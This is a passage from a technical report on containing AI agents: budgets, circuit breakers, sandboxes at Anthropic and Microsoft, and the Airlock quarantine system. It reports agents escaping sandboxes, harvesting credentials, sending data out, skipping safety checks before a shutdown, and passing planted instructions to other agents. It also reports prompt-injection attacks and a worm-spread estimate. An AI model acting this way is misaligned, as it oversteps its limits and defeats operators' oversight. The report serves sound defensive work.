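Agents can waste a lot of money without causing any other harm. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, documents 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Khan looked specifically for such incidents, so the number doesn't show how common they are. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) gives a better idea of how often the underlying flaw occurs, reporting 68 confirmed endless-loop flaws from a search of 6,549 agent projects. In one project, a planner keeps requesting plans from the model until it gets one that the program can read, with no limit on attempts.

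If each attempt costs five cents and takes five seconds, the loop costs $36 an hour, or $2,160 over a 60-hour weekend. A $20 spending limit would stop it after 400 attempts, or about 33 minutes, whether the fault was in the model, its instructions or the program reading the plan.

In HiveMind, each agent has its own token limit. The system warns the agent at 85% of the limit, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. These limits also act as bulkheads, because one runaway agent can't use up the whole group's allowance.

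Retries can prolong a brief overload. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents through one account. Three lost their connections and failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers think all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. If agents retry independently, many may do so at the same moment and overload the service again. HiveMind therefore manages all retries in one place, roughly doubling the wait after each failure and adding a random delay. In simulations with ten or more agents, HiveMind reduced the share of agents that failed from 73–100% to 0–18%.

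These simulations provide little evidence of the circuit breaker's effect. When the researchers switched off the part of HiveMind that contains the breaker, one of 11 agents failed. None failed with everything switched on, but two did in another test of the complete system in the same scenario. Switching off retries made a much larger difference, and seven agents failed. Most of the tests used a simulated model provider. In the final tests with real models running locally, every agent finished with or without HiveMind.

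Few published studies measure breakers or cells in large groups of working agents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-agent system with circuit breakers that has been in continuous use since March 2026. But the system runs on one computer and has many other controls, so it offers little evidence about breakers in a large fleet. Many agent systems may also lack breakers. None of the five popular agent tools that Agyemang and colleagues compared with HiveMind reduced traffic when errors rose or enforced token budgets.

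### Crash-only design and bad stored data

After a breaker has cut off a faulty component, the usual next step is to restart it. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes building internet services so that restarting any part is always safe. The only way to stop a part is to crash it, and it starts by recovering from a crash. Important data is kept in a separate store, and each request is marked to show whether it is safe to repeat. The off switch is outside the part and doesn't rely on the part's own code. An agent's off switch should likewise work without relying on the model.

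If restarts are quick, operators can restart a component without being sure it is at fault. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) tested this by introducing faults into an auction website modelled on eBay. Most single components restarted in about half a second, while restarting the whole server program took 19 seconds. In one experiment with three faults, an average of 78 requests failed when the researchers restarted only the suspect components, compared with 3,917 when they restarted the whole program. At those rates, an operator could restart 50 suspects, 49 of them healthy, and lose no more requests than in one full restart. If restarting a component didn't help, the recovery software restarted larger and larger parts of the system and finally called a person.

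Restarting worked less well when the stored data was bad. The researchers deleted values, replaced them with impossible ones, or replaced them with plausible but wrong ones, such as another user's identity. Restarting was usually enough in the first two cases. In the third, it got the site running again, but people often had to repair the database by hand.

The retailer's record of one kettle per carton is also plausible but wrong. Keeping data in a separate store makes it safe to crash an agent, but any error in that data, including this one, would survive the restart.

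Candea and Fox acknowledge that their design doesn't handle data errors. They suggest combining it with other methods, such as running three copies of a component and taking the majority answer. But three agents built on the same model might all misread the supplier's page in the same way.

Cells, shuffle sharding and circuit breakers suit services that handle many short requests, most of which are safe to repeat. A coding agent's session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and a crash can lose everything in its context. Fast checkpoints such as DeltaBox's would reduce the work lost in a restart, but an agent that repeats a purchase request would still buy the items twice.

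### Limits that can't grow when agents delegate

A failing agent may also hand work to other agents, so its limits have to apply to them too. *Bounded Agents* proves that the blast radius (the permitted resources whose damage weights fit within an agent's remaining budget) can't grow as work passes from agent *p*ᵢ₋₁ to agent *p*ᵢ:

BR(*p*ᵢ) ⊆ BR(*p*ᵢ₋₁)

The proof has two parts. First, software outside the model gives the new agent only permissions that both the delegating agent and the new agent's role allow, so delegation can't add any. Second, the new agent's budget can't be larger than the delegating agent's, and everything spent so far counts against it, so the remaining budget can't grow either.

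This example uses the paper's illustrative damage weights: 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database. The first agent starts with a budget of 0.90, a figure invented for this example. It changes one calendar entry and then delegates to a second agent, which immediately delegates to a third. Each delegation cuts the total budget by 30%, the paper's default. All three agents have permission to use all five resources.

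| Agent | Total budget | Already spent | Remaining | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at the start | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | All five |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.49 | Calendar entry, shared document |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Calendar entry |

The theorem only rules out growth. Without the 30% cut, the radius could stay the same however many times the agents delegated.

The proof assumes that the software accurately tracks how much of the budget has been used and applies the same damage weights to every agent. In practice, every action must also pass through this software, and the software must be protected from tampering. The proof holds even if the weights are unrealistic, but if the retailer gives its ordering system a weight of 0.1, even an agent with little budget left can place orders.

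The theorem also compares each agent only with the one that delegated to it. Ten agents working in parallel could each stay within its own budget and together do far more damage than one budget allows, unless they share a tally. The tally covers only one session, so it doesn't limit the harm from a bad memory entry that an agent reads in a later session.

The paper also covers actions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. The operator lists the forbidden combinations. A second theorem shows that no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list is complete and the software checks actions one at a time. The complete list blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after the researcher removed one pair of actions from the list.

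These controls also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused all high-impact actions that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. All of these results come from benchmarks, not working deployments.

The same tests included 510 attacks that tried to cause direct harm, and 60.4% of them succeeded because they needed only a single action that the agent had permission to take. The kettle order is an accident of this kind, since the ordering agent is allowed to buy kettles and only the quantity is wrong.

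## How Anthropic and Microsoft confine their agents, and whether sandboxes suffice

Budgets and permissions work only if an agent can't get around the software that enforces them. Anthropic and Microsoft have described how they try to ensure this in products customers already use, and which failures led them to change their designs.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

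Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of risk:

- User misuse: a person tells the agent to do something harmful, on purpose or through carelessness.
- Model misbehaviour: the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Claude models have, for example, escaped a sandbox to finish a task.
- Outside attack: someone gets at the agent through a tool, a file or the network.

It also distinguishes three components to defend: the environment where the agent runs, the model, and external content. Limits on the environment determine what the agent can reach. Training, instructions and automated filters shape what the model tends to do. External content, such as web pages and tool results, comes from sources the operator doesn't control and needs its own checks.

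Limits on an agent's environment don't depend on the cause of a failure. An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox, whether a careless user, an attacker or the model itself prompted the attempt. Defences in the model sometimes fail. In a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

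### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

A program accesses files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's code uses the same kernel as the host, the machine the sandbox runs on.

| Type | What the agent's code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Very little; rules limit what it may touch | The kernel and any files the rules permit |
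| Container | Its own view of files and running programs | The kernel |
| Micro virtual machine | Its own kernel and a few simple virtual devices | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel and a fuller set of virtual devices, such as a display | The same as a micro virtual machine, with more points of contact |

A flaw in a shared kernel can let code escape a container. gVisor, a type of container that Anthropic uses, reduces this risk by handling most of the code's requests itself, so few reach the host's kernel.

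A full virtual machine isn't necessarily safer than a microVM, because every virtual device, even a display, adds code that may contain a flaw. The security firm Trail of Bits tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine, and it often did. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that such machines expose too much code to contain a model with strong hacking skills.

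All four types also share whatever someone deliberately connects to them, such as a folder, a login or a route to a package registry.

### Anthropic's three products

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Each session gets a new file system, the container can't reach the user's computer, and the user doesn't have to judge whether commands are safe. A faulty agent can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

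Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the requests piled up. The company then added operating-system restrictions. Within them, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. This reduced permission requests by 84%.

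Experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This approach works only if they notice that the agent has gone off course, and Anthropic expects it to work less well when one person supervises several agents.

Two kinds of failure exposed gaps in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws of the first kind, which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's settings could run commands. It now waits for the user's answer before loading them.

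The other gap appeared during a February 2026 exercise. A researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards check for actions that the user didn't ask for, but here the user had typed the request. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

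When staff discussed the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, which meant investigators had put a working attack in a shared resource. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the attack.

Claude Cowork does office work, so Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge technical commands. Its code runs in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can reach only the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets its own limited token for each session. An operator can cancel that token without locking out the user, which isn't possible when agents log in with a person's account.

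At first, the software that runs the agent's loop was also inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out but kept running the agent's code inside, where the limits on files and the network still apply. It also moved local tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, onto the user's computer. This gives up more protection, because a faulty tool server there can do as much as any other program the user installs. Administrators can choose which tool servers to enable.

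Cowork's virtual machine could contact only an approved list of addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The upload succeeded even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic had treated the list as a set of safe destinations, but approving an address also permits everything that the service at that address can do. A proxy now passes only those requests to Anthropic's service that carry the session's own token.

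The isolation also prevents administrators from watching the agent live during an incident. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

### One action in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe its redesign in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Four incidents led to it, none of which involved an attacker:

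- When its login to a code-hosting service expired, the agent worked out the login process from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's secret in some code and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled one in its memory.

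In the original design, the agent's control software ran on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. The agent could therefore read the control software and might have been able to change it. Microsoft now runs the control software in a separate, trusted system and gives each agent a micro virtual machine for its code.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to fix a failing service, and the agent wants to push a change to one branch of the service's code. By Microsoft's description, the request goes through these steps:

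1. Before the agent starts, the engineer's role determines which tools, memory and systems it can use. A colleague with permission only to observe couldn't have given it the task.
2. The agent plans the fix in the trusted system and tests its code in the micro virtual machine.
3. The push would change something, so it waits for a person's approval. The agent can read without approval, and Microsoft blocks deletions.
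4. After approval, the program that makes the push asks for a credential in the usual way but receives a placeholder. The placeholder works once, for this push to this branch.
5. The request leaves through a proxy outside the virtual machine. The proxy checks those limits, replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The agent's code never holds the real credential, so it can't store, leak or use it for something else. The expired login would therefore no longer give the agent a chance to collect new credentials. Willison (2026) describes similar placeholders in sandboxes from Deno and in his own project, which also keeps the agent outside the sandbox and runs only the agent's code inside.

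Placeholders don't help when a permitted request returns a secret as ordinary text. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them. It is also building a guard that would score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, so that low-risk changes could go ahead without a person's approval. A good guard would have stopped the shutdown, because two of the five checks were missing. But the guard would also replace a fixed rule with a judgement that can be wrong.

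The published settings aren't all as strict as the design. The August article describes a network boundary that blocks outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's June guide, *network integration*, lists "Unrestricted" as the default of three modes and recommends it only for short tests without sensitive data. Microsoft may have changed the default since June, but customers should check. The permission settings are more cautious. According to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, the agent starts with read-only access. When a customer connects Google Cloud, Microsoft says that allowing the agent to write doesn't give it new permissions in Google's system, so a mistake in one setting isn't enough to give it write access there.

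### Protections that don't have to recognise a bad act

Each design combines fixed limits with checks that work only if a person or a model notices something wrong.

| Design | Works whatever the cause | Depends on recognising a bad act |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | No route to the user's computer; new file system each session | The model's own safeguards |
| Claude Code | No network by default; no changes outside the workspace | Users' approvals; automatic approval by a model |
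| Cowork | Access only to chosen folders; read-only and no-delete modes; user's credentials kept outside | Checks on what tools return |
| Azure SRE Agent | No real credentials in the virtual machine; blocked deletions; one-use placeholders | Approval of changes; planned risk scoring; filter for secrets |

The fixed limits still depend on someone setting them up correctly. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real companies because a misconfiguration had left the network open.

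In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks commands. Anthropic reports that it blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent tried ten such actions and the misses were independent, at least one would get through 84% of the time. In practice, similar actions would probably be caught or missed together.

A deliberate attack can get past auto mode much more often. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found one that he says works about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Willison recounts, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A check that judges actions one by one can therefore hinder containment as well as help it.

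People also dismiss correct warnings. *ai safety vs security* quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers rejected some of its monitors' alerts as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

None of the fixed limits in the table would have stopped the kettle order, and a one-use placeholder would work equally well for 400 kettles or 40,000. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had permissions that restricted which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

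### What passes through permitted channels

OpenAI's agents wrote to one another through a package registry they needed for their work. Other channels that agents need can spread problems in the same way.

Package descriptions are one such channel. Programmers have long had to watch for false descriptions, but *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that agents may also follow instructions hidden in them. Some agents publish a card listing their abilities so that other agents can decide which requests to send them. A malicious agent can exaggerate its abilities on its card and attract sensitive requests.

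Tool servers can change after someone has approved them. An operator can inspect a tool that runs on its own computer and keep that version, but whoever runs a remote tool can alter it at any time. Microsoft recently closed a gap that let a tool server quietly expand what it did after approval. Even a trusted tool may return a poisoned document. If the document leads an agent to send data out, Anthropic notes, the log records only a successful, authorised request, so an investigator may find nothing to trace.

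A helper agent can sometimes filter such material by reading an untrusted page and passing on only the facts. But if the main agent trusts the helper more than it would trust the page, it is more likely to believe an error that the helper repeats from the page.

Even when a sandbox works perfectly, an agent inside it can affect what happens outside through the files it writes. In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven reports on escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes the pattern they share, in which the agent writes a file inside the sandbox and a trusted program outside later runs it. The sandbox restricts the agent, but the program has its own, wider permissions.

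NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires three controls, which block agents from contacting arbitrary websites, writing files outside their workspace, and writing to configuration files anywhere. The last control applies even inside the workspace because programs outside the sandbox often act on those files. This control works without anyone inspecting what the agent wrote, but a person has to make any legitimate changes to the settings.

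Attackers can also compromise the software used to connect to a sandbox. On October 8, 2026, someone published a malicious version of the package developers use to connect to Tensorlake, a service that runs agents in isolation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran during installation on developers' own machines, where Tensorlake's sandboxes offered no protection. It stole credentials and tried to spread by publishing infected versions of its victims' packages. Researchers detected it after about 11 minutes.

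Under some circumstances, the same malware could also wipe a victim's files if someone cancelled a stolen credential, even though cancelling credentials is usually one of the safest things to do before the cause is known. This is another reason to keep a backup that the affected machine can't delete.

### Green's argument about worms

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the wider dispute at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments, and the facts he starts from support both sides.

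Some of them point to poor security work. OpenAI failed to act on the message board in May, and Green notes that staff rebuilt the registry in July without fixing a known, weeks-old flaw in its operating system. A more careful team could have avoided both mistakes.

Others suggest that agents keep finding ways out of environments that people thought were closed. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training runs of its newest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Outside investigators also still find traces of agents on public websites.

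Green then argues that agents could spread a worm, a program or message that copies itself from one victim to the next. A worm needs a way to take over an agent, and that agent must then pass it to others. OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, left instructions in a shared cache that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening with email, Slack or shared documents instead of the cache, and people's personal assistants instead of the test agents. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, though Green knew of no such attack outside a laboratory.

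This argument shows that separate sandboxes don't isolate agents that read one another's output, but not that a worm would spread widely. To spread widely, a worm has to take over, on average, more than one new agent from each agent it controls. If *N* agents read the message and each obeys with probability *p*, then *Np* has to be greater than 1. At the 0.1% success rate for single attempts on Opus 4.7, each agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At 5.5%, the middle of the range for attackers who could adapt, 19 would be enough.

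Those rates may be too reassuring, because they average over many attacks. An attacker could refine one message until it works and then send it to thousands of agents that run on the same model. The prompt in Anthropic's exercise worked 24 times out of 25, and at that rate two readers per agent would be enough for an attack to keep spreading. But that prompt came from the user, and a message from a stranger would probably work less often.

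Sandboxes could still slow a worm by limiting whom each agent can write to. If the retailer's web-reading agent can't send email, it can't pass a malicious message to a supplier's agent that way. But it can still write to the cache, because the other agents depend on the cache.

### Were the sandboxes simply badly built?

Thomas Ptacek, a security expert quoted by Willison, thinks that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable software around it. He thinks the escape is surprising only to people who assume that OpenAI had better sandboxes. Rob Whiteley argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different incident. Whiteley runs Coder, which sells environments for programmers and their agents, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

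Much of what happened fits this view, including the shared login to OpenAI's registry. The agents also used sandboxes from the company Modal, but Modal's technical chief said its isolation held. A customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code there.

This shows that the incidents of 2026 don't prove that good sandboxes fail, but it doesn't establish that they would hold. Ptacek's claim is an opinion about an older model, and stronger models may find flaws that the older one would have missed. Trail of Bits' result suggests that ordinary virtual machines are already inadequate for containing models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its standard components were dependable and that its custom-built proxy failed. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic was describing products in everyday use, while Trail of Bits set a specialised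 model to attack the virtual machine directly.

The reply is weakest when data leaves through a channel the sandbox permits. Files left Cowork's virtual machine this way even though the machine itself was not breached. Narrowing the permission helped, whereas a stronger virtual machine would not have. OpenAI has since moved its riskiest agents into virtual machines and cut off their internet access, which addresses both problems as long as the remaining services are also limited.

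Outsiders can't easily judge how good a company's sandboxes are. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, says in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that OpenAI has an understandable reason not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but that flaws are easier to find when more people can look for them.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Whiteley recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project from March 2026 that scores a sandbox's strength in each of seven layers. A score of 0 means no limit, and 1 means a limit that the agent's code can ignore. At 2, software applies a limit that the code can't bypass but an operator could change. At 3, the kernel applies a limit that nobody can undo while the code runs. At 4, the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox, as with Microsoft's credentials.

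Whiteley tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public statements:

| Layer | What it asks | Whiteley's score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | Not enough information |
| Resource limits | Can it use up memory, disk space or time? | Not enough information |
| Files | What can it read, change or delete? | Not enough information |
| Network | What can it communicate with? | 2 |
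| Credentials | Can it see or use them? | 0 or 1 |
| Actions | Can it do destructive or unauthorised things? | 0 or 1 |
| Records | Can people see what it did, when and why? | Partial |

An outsider can use these gaps to decide what to ask OpenAI. The score for credentials rests on weak evidence, because Whiteley bases it on the credentials that agents stole to move through Hugging Face's systems, which weren't part of OpenAI's sandbox. The shared login to OpenAI's registry is a better reason for a low score.

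The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation rather than from tests, though it provides a program for checking a real sandbox. Whiteley also notes that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop or the automatic replacement of credentials. The score for records doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. A fast warning wouldn't be enough by itself, since OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

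More basically, a system can score well and still leave a channel open. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Cowork would probably have met that standard before Anthropic fixed its proxy, because it limited the agent to chosen folders, filtered its network traffic and kept the user's credentials outside the sandbox. The attack succeeded because the attacker supplied a different credential for an approved service.

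The taxonomy's advice for combining products, to take the highest score at each layer, can also produce a misleading total. It is reasonable if every action has to pass through both products. But suppose one product removes the network entirely, which scores 4, and another adds a proxy so that agents can install packages, which scores 2. The combined network score would be 4, but it should be 2 because agents can now use the proxy.

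The scores also describe one sandbox at a time. Agents in a thousand sandboxes, each with its own kernel, could still exchange notes through a shared registry. For a group of agents, an operator would also need a list of every service that more than one sandbox can reach, showing which agents can write to it and which can read what others wrote.

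## AIRLOCK: tracing what was exposed and cutting only that

An operator who knew which agents had read from a shared service, and when, could stop only those that a fault had reached. Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues published in November 2026, records these reads and their times while agents work, and uses the record to decide what to stop after an alert. It runs on EdgeCitadel, software that carries everything the agents send one another.

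In an earlier version of EdgeCitadel, which Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi described in *Poster* (2026), a recorder copied the agents' messages but didn't deliver them, so it could show where a fault went but couldn't hold a message back. In Airlock's version, every message, result and device command must pass through the software before it takes effect. The released EdgeCitadel package can connect smart-home devices and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

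### Permissions and journals

Each site, usually one computer, runs a trusted program called a site daemon, which stands between the agents and everything else. An agent that wants to hand over part of its work has to ask the daemon. The daemon gives the new task only permissions that meet two conditions:

Scope(*c*) ⊆ Grant(agent(*c*)) ∩ Scope(*p*)

Here *p* is the parent task, *c* is the child task, and Grant is what the administrator allows the child's agent to do. If a planning task has no permission to switch lamps, it can't start a task that switches them, even if that task's agent is normally allowed to switch them. The daemon also ends tasks that run too long or use too many resources, and it keeps device credentials away from the agents.

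Narrower permissions, as in *Bounded Agents*, don't stop bad data from passing through a shared store. Each daemon therefore keeps a journal of the tasks it starts, what they read and write, and the external actions they take. Entries are ordered within each site but not across sites.

The daemons send their journals to a central coordinator, which builds the provenance graph. A data link means one task used another's output. A session link joins successive tasks in the same conversation or shared memory, and an authority link joins a parent task to its child. A task can be exposed only through data or session links. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the daemon assumes it used all of them.

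### The rule for exposure

Let *X*₀ be the set of outputs or tasks where the fault is thought to have begun. Airlock marks an item *v* in the graph as exposed by this rule:

exposed(*v*) ⟺ *v* ∈ *X*₀, or some link *u* → *v* has exposed(*u*) and *t*_exposed(*u*) ≤ *t*_use(*u* → *v*)

So *v* is exposed if the fault began at *v*, or if *v* used something that was already exposed at the time. The retailer's ordering agent, E, is exposed, but its supplier-email agent, D, isn't, because D read the shared memory before the planning agent, C, saved the bad plan there.

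The rule depends on the sites' clocks agreeing closely enough to put reads and writes in the right order. It also defines exposure by access, so an agent that reads the bad carton size counts as exposed even if it ignores the value.

### Full quarantine

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. The controller, the part of the coordinator that decides what to stop, traces forward from *X*₀, pauses all exposed tasks and withdraws their permission to act outside the system. It also holds the exposed outputs and any pending actions. The controller doesn't need to calculate costs to do this, and agents that never used the faulty data can continue.

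Quarantine can stop more than necessary. A smart-home assistant that has read a bad lamp schedule may still be able to tell someone when their next meeting starts. If only lamp commands could do harm, taking away the assistant's control of the lamps would be enough.

### Choosing the cheapest cut

Airlock's second method looks for the least disruptive way to separate exposed tasks from the actions the operator wants to protect. It builds a new graph of what could happen next, including running tasks, unread results, scheduled actions and one further step that each task's permissions allow. The exposed tasks are at one end of the graph, *s*, and the protected actions are at the other, *t*.

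The controller can hold a task, its outputs or a single message, and later release it. It can also permanently withdraw a permission, a credential or an agent's access to a target. Each switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), a rough estimate of the healthy work it would stop, and removes a set of links *R*(*a*). The controller looks for the set of switches *C* that solves

minimise Σ *c*(*a*) over *a* in *C*, so that no path leads from *s* to *t*

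Suppose the assistant is the only exposed agent that can switch lamps. Withdrawing its lamp permission counts as 1 unit of disruption, blocking all lamps counts as 3 because other agents use them too, and pausing the assistant counts as 5. Any of these would stop its lamp commands, so the controller chooses the least disruptive and withdraws the permission. If four exposed agents could each switch the lamps, withdrawing all four lamp permissions would count as 4, and blocking the lamps would be less disruptive.

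A switch also has to take effect in time. Airlock counts switch *a* as removing link *e* only if

*t*_now + β + *L* < *d*(*e*)

where β is a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds, *L* is the expected delay at the site that applies the switch, and *d*(*e*) is the earliest time the link could take effect. The default for *L* is 400 milliseconds. In the example, suppose the assistant's site has that delay but the lamps' site needs only 100 milliseconds, and a faulty lamp command is due in 300. Withdrawing the permission or pausing the assistant would take up to 450 milliseconds, while blocking the lamps would take at most 150. The cheapest cut that works in time now costs 3.

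In tests with an added four-second delay, a version that ignored deadlines let through a faulty action in one of 12 runs, while the full version let through none. One failure is weak evidence that checking deadlines helps, but the reason for checking them is sound.

### Why the problem is hard, and when it is easy

Finding a minimum cut is easy when each link is weighted and removed separately, but hard when one action removes several links at once. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (Zhang and Tang, 2019) describes a version in which each link has a label, and removing a label removes every link that carries it. A credential shared by several agents works like such a label.

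Suppose exposed agents have six routes to a protected device. Cancelling credential X closes routes 1 to 4, cancelling Y closes 1, 2 and 5, and cancelling Z closes 3, 4 and 6. Cancelling Y and Z is enough to close all six. Starting with X because it closes the most routes would mean cancelling all three credentials, since Y and Z are still needed to close routes 5 and 6.

This is an example of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Zhan and colleagues show that Airlock's general problem includes set cover. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a cost much below ln *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the number of routes. For 1,000 routes, that is about seven times the minimum.

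The problem becomes easy again if the switches at each agent or device are nested or don't overlap. Pausing the assistant stops everything that withdrawing its lamp permission would, and more, so these two switches are nested. The switches for credentials X and Y overlap but aren't nested, because each closes a route that the other leaves open.

With nested switches, the controller can treat each cost as the capacity of a pipe. In the first lamp example, water from the assistant passes through pipes of capacity 5, 1 and 3 in a row, so at most 1 unit gets through. With four exposed agents, four pipes of capacity 1 run into the lamps' pipe of capacity 3, so at most 3 units get through. In any such network, the maximum flow equals the cost of the lowest-cost cut, so one maximum-flow calculation gives the exact answer. This calculation took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

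A credential shared by several agents is an exception to this pattern because revoking it removes links at more than one agent. With up to 12 such exceptions, Airlock tries every combination of them, which takes at most 2¹², or 4,096, flow calculations. With more, it uses a general optimisation program that gives an exact answer but may take much longer. Giving each agent its own credential therefore makes containment faster to calculate as well as more precise.

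### Why temporary holds stay on until every site confirms

Two sites can both look safe while a faulty message is travelling between them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes one site that correctly reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another that correctly reports an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. The message can still cause harm after both reports.

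A reply confirming a cancellation is weak evidence that the work will stop, because another system may already have accepted it. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, a previously scheduled action still went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. The system refused it in both runs that also had a barrier where the action would take effect.

Airlock handles this in three steps:

1. It applies the cheapest cut at once and tells the sites to hold new outputs from every task the exposed data could still reach. If some protected action is due too soon, it also freezes everything leaving the exposed tasks.
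2. Each site confirms that its switches are on and reports its latest journal position. The controller reads every journal up to that position, updates the list of exposed tasks, and checks that no route to a protected action remains. The moment when all this is true is called τ₁.
3. It recalculates the cut from the fuller record and releases the temporary holds it no longer needs, checking before each release that no route reopens.

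If a site doesn't answer, the controller marks the result as indeterminate and keeps all the holds, because releasing one early could let out a message that no journal had yet reported. In a simplified model of the system, leaving out the holds on new outputs let faulty actions through after τ₁ in 31 of 400 runs, while the full procedure let none through.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no exposed task can carry out a protected action after τ₁. The proof assumes that every exchange passes through EdgeCitadel and that *X*₀ contains the true origins. It doesn't cover actions between the alert and τ₁, a gap that lasted 0.18 seconds in the median run of the main tests.

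### The smart-home service at a late alert

In the smart-home service with the corrupted device schedule, the late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, in the median run, 15 of the 81 tasks were exposed and the assistant had carried out seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 wrong commands could still be prevented, and the first was due 7.6 seconds after the alert.

One of the responses tested is *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a neural network to judge, after each round of conversation, which agents seem to be under attack. It then cuts those agents' outgoing links for the next round. In one of the G-Safeguard paper's tests, with agents in a chain, this reduced the attack's success rate after three rounds from 45.9% to 27.5%. The Airlock tests gave every method the same correct alert, so they tested only how G-Safeguard cuts links,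 not how well it finds the faulty agent.

These are the average results per run after the late alert:

| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Contaminated answers to users | Correct commands by a separate automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links (G-Safeguard) | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
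| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
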